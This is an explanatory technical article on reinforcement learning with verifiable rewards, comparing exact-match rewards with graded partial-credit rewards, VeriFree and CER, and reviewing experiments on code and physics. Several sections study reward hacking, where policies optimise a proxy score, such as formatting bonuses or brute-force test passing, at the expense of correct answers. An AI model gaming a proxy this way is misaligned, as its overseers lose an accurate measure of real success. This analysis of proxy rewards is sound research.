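# Graded rewards and exact-match rewards: when the expected objective is the same, and what still changes in training

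## How a model is trained on right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each question several times, the program scores every attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tulu 3* for a set-up in which a simple checking function replaces the reward model, the separate neural network that scored attempts in earlier methods. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) called RLVR the dominant way of training models to reason in *Reasoning Arena*.

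The simplest score is an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the model's final answer is the same string as the answer stored with the question, and 0 otherwise. Some newer methods instead use a graded reward, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The papers introducing two of these methods, VeriFree and Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), prove that their scores have the same expected value as the exact-match reward. This guarantees less than it seems to, because of how training uses a score to change the model.

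### One question, from prompt to score

Take the question "What is the value of x in the equation 2x + 3 = 7?", which Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use to set out their notation. Call the question $q$. The training data hold a reference answer for it, $a^*$, which here is the string "2". The language model, seen as a probability distribution over the texts it may produce, is the policy, written $\pi$. It first writes a reasoning trace $s$ (subtract 3 from both sides, so 2x = 4; divide by 2) and then a final answer $a$. Because the model writes from left to right, the probability of the whole output is a product:

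$$\pi(s,a\mid q)=\pi(s\mid q)\,\pi(a\mid s,q)$$

The checker compares the answer $a$, not the trace, with $a^*$ and returns the reward $R$. If $a^*$ is "2", the answer "2" gets a reward of 1 even when the trace is full of mistakes. The answer "x = 2" gets 0 because the strings differ, even if the trace is faultless. Checkers used in practice often have rules that allow such differences, at least in mathematics, but the equivalence proofs for VeriFree and CER concern strict string comparison.

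How much reward does the policy earn on average? Fix a trace $s$. The chance that the policy now writes the reference answer is $P(s)=\pi(a^*\mid s,q)$, the trace success probability, and since a match pays 1 and everything else pays 0, this chance is also the expected reward for that trace. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the paper that introduced VeriFree, then average over traces:

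$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s,q)\,\mathbb{1}\{a=a^*\}\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{s}[P(s)]=p$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The result, $p$, is the success probability, which is the chance that the policy's answer to this question matches the reference.

Suppose the policy does the algebra correctly with probability 0.6, and writes "2" in 95% of these cases. With probability 0.3 it adds 3 where it should subtract and gets 2x = 10, but still writes "2" in 2% of these cases. With probability 0.1 the trace ends without a result, and the policy guesses "2" in 24% of these cases. Then $p$ = 0.57 + 0.006 + 0.024 = 0.6. Over many attempts the average exact-match reward approaches 0.6, and a policy that reached 0.6 through a different mixture of traces would have the same expected reward. For a whole dataset, the training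 objective is the average of $p$ over the questions.

### From a score to a change in the model

Training has to move the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so that $p$ goes up. A comparison of two strings has no slope to follow, so the gradient has to come from the probabilities with which the policy produces its outputs. The standard rule is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Write $y$ for a complete output, trace and answer together. The derivation takes three lines:

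$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi(y\mid q)$$

$$=\sum_y \pi(y\mid q)\,R(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(y\mid q)}{\pi(y\mid q)}$$

$$=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid q)\big]$$

The derivation requires only multiplying and dividing by $\pi$ and recognising the resulting fraction as the derivative of a logarithm. Its first step assumes that $R(y)$ does not depend on $\theta$. This is true when the reward is a string comparison, but not when it is computed from the policy's own probabilities, as in VeriFree and CER.

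The last line describes a training procedure. The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid q)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the output $y$ more likely. The procedure samples some outputs, multiplies each one's direction by its reward, averages the results, and takes a small step in the averaged direction. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, each direction splits into a part for the trace, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s\mid q)$, and a part for the answer, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s,q)$, and the same reward multiplies both. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) points out that with 0/1 rewards, this procedure looks much like ordinary supervised learning on the model's own correct outputs. The paper also notes that, as a result, a model that never produces a correct answer cannot learn this way, however sophisticated the algorithm.

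The plain recipe is correct on average but noisy, and practitioners usually subtract a baseline $b$ from each reward before multiplying. The difference between reward and baseline is the advantage. An output that does better than the baseline becomes more likely, and one that does worse becomes less likely. It may look as though subtracting something must change what the model is learning, but the expected update stays the same as long as $b$ does not depend on the output it applies to:

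$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid q)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi(y\mid q)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Probabilities always sum to 1, so pushing every output up by the same amount is no push at all.

A toy policy shows how a baseline reduces noise. The policy has one parameter and two possible outputs, one right with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and one wrong. The derivative of the log-probability is $1-p$ for the right output and $-p$ for the wrong one. At $p$ = 0.6 and without a baseline, a single sample gives an update of 0.4 when the output is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.24. With a baseline of 0.6, the update is 0.16 when the output is right and 0.36 when it is wrong. The average is still 0.24, but the standard deviation is half as large.

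The success probability is of course unknown during training. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, proposed estimating the baseline from the other attempts at the same question. With a group of $N$ attempts, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

This method is called REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets the weight 1 − 3/15 = 0.8 and each wrong one gets 0 − 4/15, about −0.27. The attempts are independent samples, so the average of the other fifteen rewards does not depend on attempt $i$, and the argument about the constant $b$ still applies. Leaving out the attempt's own reward changes only the scale of the update. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, gives an equivalent form in which every attempt has the plain group average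 as its baseline and the sum is divided by $N-1$ instead of $N$. With 16 attempts, using the plain average but still dividing by $N$ gives an expected update in the right direction with 15/16 of the right length.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for using RLOO on language models. They were training on human preferences, where the standard algorithm, PPO, treats each word-piece as a separate decision and needs a second network to estimate baselines. They got better results with a simpler method by treating the whole output as one decision and using RLOO. They argue that a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations, so noise is less of a problem than in other uses of REINFORCE. Xiao and colleagues also train with RLOO, using 16 attempts per question. Another common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO),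 subtracts the group average and usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### Why right and wrong is a sparse signal

Now take a question much harder than 2x + 3 = 7, which the policy answers correctly with probability $p$ = 0.01. The chance that all 16 attempts fail is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%. Then every reward is 0, so every baseline and advantage is also 0, and the rewards provide no update even though the policy has generated 16 long traces.

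The chance of an all-wrong group depends heavily on both the success probability and the size of the group:

| Success probability | 8 attempts, all wrong | 16 attempts, all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 2.8% |

A group in which every attempt succeeds also gives no update, because every reward equals the baseline of 1. An update therefore requires a mixed group, which has probability $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that this is close to $Np$ for small $p$. At $p$ = 0.001, it takes about sixty groups of 16, or roughly a thousand attempts, to get one that gives an update.

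The RLOO update is still correct on average when successes are this rare. The whole expected gradient comes from the 15% of groups that contain a success. In a group of 16 with one success, the success gets weight 1 and each of the fifteen failures gets −1/15. Because these updates are large and infrequent, a training run of limited length may include very few of them.

Groups without an update are common in ordinary runs, not only in hard cases such as a success probability of 0.01. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and logic problems with an exact-match reward and groups of 8. Under standard GRPO, the share of groups with mixed rewards ranged from only 37% for the smaller model on logic to 53% for the larger model on mathematics. In *Reasoning Arena*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics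 and science questions. All-wrong groups dominated early on, and all-right groups became more frequent as the model improved. Every group with identical rewards went to a judge model, and these made up between 43% and 47% of all groups over the runs. Losing about half the groups therefore doesn't seem unusual, though these shares depend on how well the questions suit the model and would not carry over to another dataset.

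In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before its first success, up to 256. The model has the most to learn from problems still unsolved at that point, but those problems are also the most likely to produce groups with no update.

### What a graded reward is supposed to add

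Graded rewards are used in the hope that sixteen wrong attempts are seldom equally wrong. If their scores differ, the advantages no longer vanish, and even a group with no correct answer gives some indication of how to update the model. In an example from Xiao and colleagues' own training, the model was asked how many positive multiples of 7 below 1000 end in the digit 3, and it answered 14, 13 and 94 on different attempts. An exact-match reward gives 1 to 14, the correct answer, and 0 to the others. CER gave only 0.752 to the correct answer, 0.313 to 13 and 0.00004 to 94. Xiao and colleagues attribute the score of 0.313 to 13's closeness to 14, although nothing in the formula measures distance between numbers.

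Some indirect evidence suggests that sparse rewards are what hold exact-match training back. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) studies small models that query a search engine before they answer. The models did worse when trained on exact match alone than when trained on a graded score for word overlap with the reference. The proposed explanation is that nearly all attempts in a group scored 0 under exact match, while their word-overlap scores still differed. The researchers had not recorded how much the rewards varied within groups, so they could not test this directly. However, exact match produced the smallest gradients in every repetition, which is consistent with the explanation.

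A finer score is only useful if it still rewards the right thing. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on models that repair software, responds to this worry by refining the rewards among attempts with the same test result while keeping the tests as the definition of success. VeriFree and CER rely on a proof about expected values. But there are four different things that a change of reward might leave intact:

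- The expected value is preserved if the old and the new reward have the same average under every policy considered.
- The expected gradient is preserved if the two training rules make the same parameter update on average.
- The ranking of policies is preserved if a policy that beats another in expected reward before the change also beats it afterwards.
- The best policy is preserved if whatever maximises the expected old reward also maximises the expected new one.

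Giving a reward of 2 for a match instead of 1 doubles the expected value and the expected gradient but doesn't change the ranking of policies or which policy is best. Davis and Recht observe more generally that, on a single question, maximising any increasing function of $p$, the probability of a correct answer, is the same problem as maximising $p$. Averaging such a function over several questions can change the ranking, but the best policy stays the same if the model is flexible enough to get every question right every time.

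## Why a fixed partial-credit score cannot match exact match for every policy

The most direct way to grade answers is to set each answer's score before training and keep it the same as the model changes. For the question about multiples of 7, a designer might give 14 a score of 1, 13 a score of 0.6 for being close, and 94 a score of 0. Many graded rewards are fixed in this way, including word overlap with the reference and the share of tests that a program passes. If a fixed score differs from exact match on any answer, the two have different expected values under at least one policy.

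### Equal expected value forces equal scores

Write $r(a)$ for the score of answer $a$, and $\pi(a\mid q)$ for the overall chance that the policy ends with that answer, averaged over traces. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_a \pi(a\mid q)\,r(a)$$

Suppose the expected score equals the success probability $p$ for every policy. A policy that always answers 13 has expected score $r(13)$ and success probability 0, so $r(13)=0$. By the same argument, every other wrong answer also scores 0. A policy that always gives the correct answer, 14, has success probability 1, so $r(14)=1$. Therefore $r$ must be the exact-match score.

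The proof also works if we consider only policies that give every string some probability, as real language models do. Moving a small probability $\delta$ from 13 to 14 in any such policy raises the success probability by $\delta$ and the expected score by $\delta\,(r(14)-r(13))$, so the two stay equal only if $r(14)-r(13)=1$. The same holds for each wrong answer, so all wrong answers share some score $c$ and the right one earns $c+1$. The expected score is then $c+p$, which equals $p$ only if $c=0$.

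A fixed score that depends on the trace, for example one with a bonus for showing units, cannot match exact match for every policy either. The same argument applies, with whole outputs in place of answers.

It is easy to choose partial-credit scores whose expected value equals the success probability for one particular policy, but the two can differ once the policy changes. If the correct answer is 14 and a policy answers 14 half the time and 13 and 94 a quarter of the time each, then respective scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 give an expected score of 0.5, which equals the success probability. If training changes the answer probabilities to 60%, 20% and 20%, the expected score becomes 0.56, while the success probability is 0.6. VeriFree and CER avoid this mismatch by computing the reward from the policy's own probabilities, so the scores change as the policy does.

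### Keeping the ranking is almost as demanding

A designer might settle for less than equal expected values and ask only that the score put policies in the same order as exact match. This still forces the score to be a positive linear rescaling of exact match:

$$r(a)=\beta+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}\{a=a^*\},\qquad \alpha>0$$

The policy that always answers 13 and the one that always answers 94 both have success probability 0, so they tie under exact match and must also tie under $r$, which gives $r(13)=r(94)$. The same holds for any two wrong answers, so they all share a score $\beta$. The policy that always answers 14 must rank above both, so $r(14)$ is larger than $\beta$, and $\alpha$ is the difference. Conversely, any score of this form has expected value $\beta+\alpha p$, which increases with $p$ and so ranks policies in the same order as exact match.

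The proof relies on ties, and it is natural to ask why anyone should care about them. If neither policy is ever right, what is the harm in ranking 13 above 94? The trouble is that breaking this tie also reverses comparisons in which one policy really is better:

| Policy | Success probability | Expected graded score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 half the time, 94 half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
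| Always 13 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always 94 | 0 | 0 |

The policy that is right half the time scores less than the policy that is never right. More generally, a policy that answers 14 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 94 otherwise scores $\varepsilon$, so it scores less than the always-13 policy whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 0.6. Reducing the credit for 13 to 0.1 lowers this threshold to 0.1 but does not remove it. The same reversal is possible under any score with three or more values, because such a score gives two wrong answers different scores. A policy that gives the right answer with a small enough probability, and the lower-scoring wrong answer otherwise, scores less than a policy that always gives the higher-scoring wrong answer.

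Such reversals can affect the direction of training. Consider a policy with one adjustable number per answer, where each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. It currently answers 14 with probability 0.02, 13 with probability 0.90 and 94 with probability 0.08. A small gradient step on the exact-match objective makes 14 more likely, but a small step on the graded objective makes it less likely, even without sampling noise. This happens because 13 scores slightly above the average of 0.56 and is so common that its number rises about four times as much as the number for 14. In this example, 14 begins to gain once 94 has nearly disappeared and 13 is no longer above average, but a real run might end before that point.

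With many questions, the factor $\alpha$ must also be the same for every question, because a question with twice the factor gets twice the weight in the average. The constant $\beta$ may differ between questions, since it adds the same amount to every policy's total.

### The best policy survives, if the model can reach it

Partial credit still has the same best policy as exact match if the reference answer alone has the top score. No policy can then have an expected score above $r(a^*)$, and only a policy that always gives the reference answer reaches it. The scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 meet this condition, as do most partial-credit schemes that people propose.

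This guarantee is about the best of all conceivable policies, which a model of limited ability may be unable to learn, so it doesn't determine which of the policies the model can learn will score best. Suppose a small model can learn only two ways of handling the question. A proper count gives the correct answer, 14, half the time and 94 the other half, while a shortcut always gives 13. The proper count has the higher expected score under exact match (0.5 against 0), but the shortcut has the higher expected score under the graded reward (0.6 against 0.5).

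How much does a high graded score say about success? Let the reference answer earn 1, let all scores lie between 0 and 1, and write $m$ for the highest score of any wrong answer. Each wrong answer adds between 0 and $m$, so the expected score lies between $p$ and $p+(1-p)m$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]-m}{1-m}\;\le\; p\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[r]$$

With $m$ = 0.6, a policy can average 0.6 without ever being right, and a policy that averages 0.8 may be right only half the time. With $m$ = 0.1, a policy that averages 0.8 must have a success probability of at least about 0.78. The bound also implies that the average score can rank two policies in the wrong order only if their success probabilities differ by less than $m$.

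Keeping partial credit small works well enough on easy questions, but people want partial credit mainly for hard ones. There the success probability might be 0.01, and nearly every comparison between policies falls inside a margin of 0.1. Under GRPO, shrinking the credit also doesn't shrink its effect in a group where every answer is wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the small differences back up.

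### The general result on proxy rewards

The reversal of 13 and the half-right policy is a simple case of a more general result. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when it is safe to optimise a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. The two are therefore not hackable if the proxy only creates or breaks ties.

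Their examples include a robot that cleans some of three rooms, with a true reward of 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic does, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms. Leaving things out of a reward can therefore be safe if they are small enough compared with what remains.

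This safety no longer holds when the robot may choose at random. The main theorem applies to any set of policies containing an open subset, which roughly means some policy together with every sufficiently small change to it. On such a set, two rewards that are neither constant nor hackable must rank all policies identically, because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If one linear function never falls where another rises, in any direction around a point, both must rise in the same direction.

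Skalse and colleagues prove that considering only good policies does not avoid the problem either, and the multiples-of-7 example shows why. A policy that answers 14 with probability 0.99 and 94 otherwise has an expected graded score of 0.99. A policy that answers 14 with probability 0.98 and 13 otherwise is right less often but has a higher expected graded score, 0.992.

With a finite set of policies, however, a graded score can differ from exact match without reversing any of its rankings. If the only candidates are always-14, always-13 and always-94, the graded score only breaks a tie. Skalse and colleagues state that every finite set has some interesting proxy of this kind, provided the policies do not all behave alike. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends the theory to planning with inaccurate simulations, finds that the theorem needs another condition: the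 policies must not all lie on one line. For example, always-14, always-94 and an even mixture of the two lie on a line. Any reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays flat along it, so no interesting proxy can differ from the true reward without reversing it. The correction is minor, and the same paper re-derives the main theorem by another method.

It is less clear which case describes a language model. A model samples its answers, so it is not limited to a few deterministic policies. But it has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent form a lower-dimensional subset of all policies, which need not contain an open subset. Skalse and colleagues give examples of such infinite sets, some with safe proxies and some without, and leave the general question open. I expect most models to be flexible enough for the simple reversals to occur on a single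 question with a handful of plausible answers, but the theorem does not prove this.

Hackability is also a strict standard. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice, and suggest a looser definition that ignores reversals below some size. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

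Under this standard, the scores of 1, 0.6 and 0 are harmless for a model that can learn to answer 14 every time, but not for the small model with only two options. If its base policy is the proper count, which answers 14 or 94, the graded score and exact match agree perfectly on those answers, so their correlation is 1. Yet the shortcut to 13, an answer the base policy never gives, is the best available policy for the graded score and has a success probability of 0.

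### Potential-based shaping can credit steps but not answers

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of states and receives a reward at each move. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi$, called its potential, which might express how promising the state is. The agent then receives an extra reward at each move equal to the change in potential.

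For a language model, the state $x_t$ is the question plus the text written so far, and each move adds a piece of text. The extra reward for one move is

$$F(x_t,x_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1})-\Phi(x_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$, as is usual for language models, the sum over an output of $T$ moves is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(x_{t+1})-\Phi(x_t)\big]=\Phi(x_T)-\Phi(x_0)$$

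Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Finished outputs have potential 0 by convention, so only $-\Phi(x_0)$ remains. The expected total reward is therefore $p-\Phi(x_0)$. Since $\Phi(x_0)$ depends only on the question, the ranking of policies is the same as under exact match.

In the multiples-of-7 question, this allows credit for intermediate steps without changing an attempt's total reward. A product $7k$ ends in 3 only when $k$ ends in 9, and it is below 1000 only when $k$ is at most 142, so $k$ can take fourteen values: 9, 19 and so on up to 139. Let the potential be 0 at the start, 0.3 once the trace contains the fact about the last digit, and 0.6 once it also contains the upper limit. An attempt that finds both facts and answers 14 earns 0.3 + 0.3, loses 0.6 at the end and gains 1 for the match, for a total of 1. An attempt that finds both facts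 but miscounts and answers 13 earns 0.3 + 0.3 and then loses 0.6, for a total of 0.

Suppose the designer lets an output ending in 13 keep its potential of 0.6 instead of following the convention of setting it to zero. The attempt then totals 0.6, the same as the old partial-credit score, and all the reversals return. Potential-based shaping therefore cannot grade final answers.

Shaping also doesn't help with sparse rewards when training treats the whole output as one decision, as RLOO does. If all sixteen attempts at a question are wrong, they have the same total reward, so every advantage is still 0. If training instead weights each move by the rewards that follow it, the shaping terms from $x_t$ onward sum to $-\Phi(x_t)$. This sum depends only on text already written, so it acts as a baseline and leaves the expected update unchanged. Shaping can still speed up methods that learn step-by-step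 estimates of future reward, or that give nearby rewards more weight than distant ones.

Ng and colleagues also show that any added reward not based on a potential may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Partial credit preserves the best policy in the earlier result because the designer does know more there: a match scores 1, and no wrong answer can score as much. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) recalls what can go wrong without such knowledge. A simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. With a potential, riding away from the goal would have lost as much reward as riding towards it had gained.

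### Pass rates and all-or-nothing rewards for code

This does not prove that partial credit makes training worse. A score that misranks some policies may still help if training never comes near those policies. Code is a good place to check this because the fraction of tests a program passes is an obvious partial score.

*Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a report on an 8-billion-parameter model for mathematics and code, compared the two rewards. In one run, the reward was the share of tests passed, so a program that passed 4 of 16 tests earned 0.25. In the other, a program earned a positive reward if it passed every test and a negative reward otherwise, which is a positive linear rescaling of an all-or-nothing score. Both runs started from the same early checkpoint and lasted 100 steps. On LiveCodeBench V5, a benchmark of programming problems, the model trained on the share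 of tests passed scored 61.0 and the other scored 59.2.

Su and colleagues also cite higher average rewards during training with partial credit, but this is weak evidence because a program's share of passed tests can never be lower than its all-or-nothing score. The 1.8-point gain on the benchmark is more informative, but it comes from one comparison over a short training run.

A larger comparison did not find a lasting gain. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models for 768 steps each, with 16 attempts per problem and all other settings held constant. They used 3,521 training problems and 403 test problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and in at least one of 16 attempts (pass@16):

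| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@1, all or nothing | Pass@16, share of tests | Pass@16, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.9 | 40.6 | 55.6 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 40.8 | 41.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 44.2 | 46.4 | 56.8 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.8 | 22.9 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

Three of the four differences in pass@1 are negligible. With 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing reward is ahead in all four comparisons by around two points, or roughly eight of 403 problems. Chance could easily explain one such gap, but it is a less likely explanation for four in the same direction.

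With GRPO, the first model learned faster at the start under partial credit, but the lead then faded. This may explain the result in *Klear-Reasoner*, where training stopped after 100 steps. Li and colleagues also tried switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing rewards after 256 steps. The model finished with 40.6 on pass@1 and 57.8 on pass@16, almost the same as with all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

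Too little variation in the scores does not explain the lack of a lasting gain. Among groups with any variation in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different values. To test whether the updates made correct programs more likely, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which every attempt in the group had failed and obtained a correct program for each from a stronger model. One small update based on the failed attempts hardly changed the probability of the correct program. When they added a rewritten correct program to the group, the probability clearly rose.

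One explanation is that failed programs can score well for the wrong reasons. For example, one problem asks for the product, modulo 12345, of all the other entries in a matrix for each entry. A brute-force program that computed with enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. A program that used the right approach but contained a logical error scored lower. Training on these scores reinforces the brute-force approach, even though it cannot be repaired.

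To see how common this is, Li and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that a small fix could repair and those with a fundamentally unsuitable approach. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups. In 116 of those, the best-scoring program with an unsuitable approach passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable one. These labels depend on one model's judgement, but the pattern is the 13-and-94 problem in practice, with the score often ranking wrong answers in the wrong order for learning.

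### Partial credit for form and for verified steps

In code, the partial score at least measures whether the program works, but other schemes reward features that only tend to accompany a right answer. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images on 2,268 physics problems, and compared a binary reward with a five-part dense reward. The dense reward gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.10 for putting an answer in the required box, 0.15 for recognisable units and 0.20 for a well-formed fraction, and subtracted 0.25 for breaking a conservation law. The total was capped at 1, and a wrong answer could receive up to 0.45 from the three smaller bonuses.

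In Yang's worked example, the correct answer is 19.6 newtons. A wrong answer of 42.0 with units and a fraction earns 0.45, while a near miss of 19.8 with units but no fraction earns 0.25. Two other failed attempts earn 0.30 and 0. If these four attempts made up a group, the average reward would be 0.25. The near miss would get an advantage of 0, and the well-formatted 42.0 would get the largest positive advantage.

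After 60 training steps from the same random seed, the binary reward was ahead on three of four open-ended benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Binary | Dense | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 32.2 | 23.3 | +8.9 |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 45.4 | 40.5 | +4.9 |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6 | 19.2 | +6.4 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 37.0 | 37.7 | −0.7 |

The dense reward was ahead on multiple-choice questions by at most 0.6 points. Yang ran the binary version with three seeds and the dense version with only one. The largest gap in the table, on PhysReason, is among the least certain because the binary results there had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, although the comparison used the binary seed that scored lowest on that benchmark. The gaps on PhysOlym-A and OlympiadBench-Physics are more convincing because the standard deviations were only 1.7 and 1.5 points.

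The dense reward changed the order of 14.3% of within-group pairs of attempts, and 87% of these changes were among wrong answers. Yang concludes that the model mostly learned about formatting from the dense reward. Dividing by the standard deviation gives normalised advantages a variance of 1 under any non-constant reward, so Yang's further argument, that a binary reward gives them their maximum variance of 1, is not a reason to prefer a binary reward.

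Partial credit has done much better when it rewards verified progress. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) broke hard mathematics problems into chains of sub-questions with checkable answers. When a model solved a problem in fewer than half of its attempts, it tried again with the sub-questions in the prompt. Half of the reward was for sub-answers, and each correct one counted only if all earlier ones were also right. The model earned the other half only if the whole chain and the final answer were right.

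An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 65.86% on four mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 55.80% when only the final answer was rewarded. With a different set of training problems, the averages were 62.36% and 53.58%. These gains are much larger than any in the code experiments. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the sub-questions also gave the model a plan for solving the problem.

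The score in *SCOPE-RL* still misranks policies. A policy that always gets every sub-answer right but fails at the last step earns 0.5, while one that solves the whole problem 40% of the time and otherwise fails at the first sub-question earns 0.4. But a model that has learned all the intermediate steps is probably close to solving the problem, while learning to write neat fractions may not bring a model any closer.

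A second stage of training in *SCOPE-RL* gave wrong answers 0 and graded only the correct ones, using another model's judgement of how useful and concise the reasoning was. Under this scheme, a less accurate policy can still score higher. A policy that is right 60% of the time, with an average quality of 0.5 on its correct answers, earns 0.30, while one that is right 40% of the time with an average quality of 0.9 earns 0.36. In the experiments, though, accuracy rose slightly, from 65.86% to 66.35% with the first set of problems, while the average output became about 16% shorter.

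## Graded rewards that do keep the expected value

The proof that a partial-credit score cannot have the same expected value as exact match for every policy assumes that an output's score stays the same while the policy changes, and that the output alone determines the score. Dropping either assumption allows graded rewards whose expected value is always $p$. VeriFree and CER compute scores from the policy's own probabilities, so an output's score changes during training. A correction for unreliable checkers assigns a fixed score to each verdict, but the verdict is partly random, so the same output can get different scores.

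The idea of rewards that agree only on average is older than RLVR. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) aimed to move delayed rewards closer to the actions that earn them. They call two tasks return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Such tasks therefore have the same best policies. In strictly return-equivalent tasks, the expected totals also agree for each episode. VeriFree and CER meet only the weaker condition, since an attempt that earns 1 under exact match may earn 0.2 under VeriFree.

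### VeriFree averages over the answer

Both methods rely on the law of total expectation. For a random quantity $X$ with an expected value, and any other random quantity $Y$,

$$\mathbb{E}[X]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y]\big]$$

If we group the outcomes by $Y$, average $X$ within each group, and then average the results, weighting each group by its probability, we get the overall average of $X$. Replacing a reward with its average within each group therefore leaves its expected value unchanged, however we choose the groups.

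For VeriFree, $X$ is the exact-match reward $R$ and $Y$ is the reasoning trace $s$. Among all attempts with the same trace, the average exact-match reward is the trace success probability, $\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]=P(s)$. VeriFree uses $P(s)$ as the reward for the trace. By the law of total expectation, $\mathbb{E}[P(s)]=\mathbb{E}[R]=p$, so the two rewards have the same expected value. In the earlier example of 2x + 3 = 7, a trace with correct algebra would get a reward of 0.95, and one with the sign error would get 0.02.

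Zhou and colleagues compute this reward without using the model's own answer. After the model writes a trace, they append the reference answer $a^*$ from the training data and run the model once over the combined text to get the probability of $a^*$. This step takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any more text.

However, the calculation matches the model's real chance of writing $a^*$ only if the text is cut in the right place. Language models read and write tokens, which are word-pieces, and the same characters can form different tokens depending on what follows them. If the cut falls inside a token, the program may measure the probability of a token sequence the model would hardly ever produce. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the trace just before the closing bracket of the tag that introduces the answer, because standard vocabularies have no token that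 spans this point. The probability must also include the end of the answer. Otherwise, a reference answer of "2" would get credit when the model was about to write "25".

The impossibility proof does not apply to VeriFree because $P(s)$ depends on both the trace and the policy. A policy that always answers 13 gets zero reward, since $P(s)=0$ after every trace. Another policy can write the same trace, then give the reference answer 90% of the time, and get a reward of 0.9.

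An extreme case of the same law shows that an equal expected value doesn't guarantee learning. If all attempts at a question form a single group, each gets the reward $p$. This reward has the right expected value under every policy, but every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing.

### CER averages VeriFree's reward over traces with the same answer

VeriFree gives a score to a trace, while CER gives a score to an answer. Grouping the exact-match rewards by answer would achieve nothing, because all attempts with the same answer already have the same reward. Xiao and colleagues instead group the values of $P(s)$ by answer:

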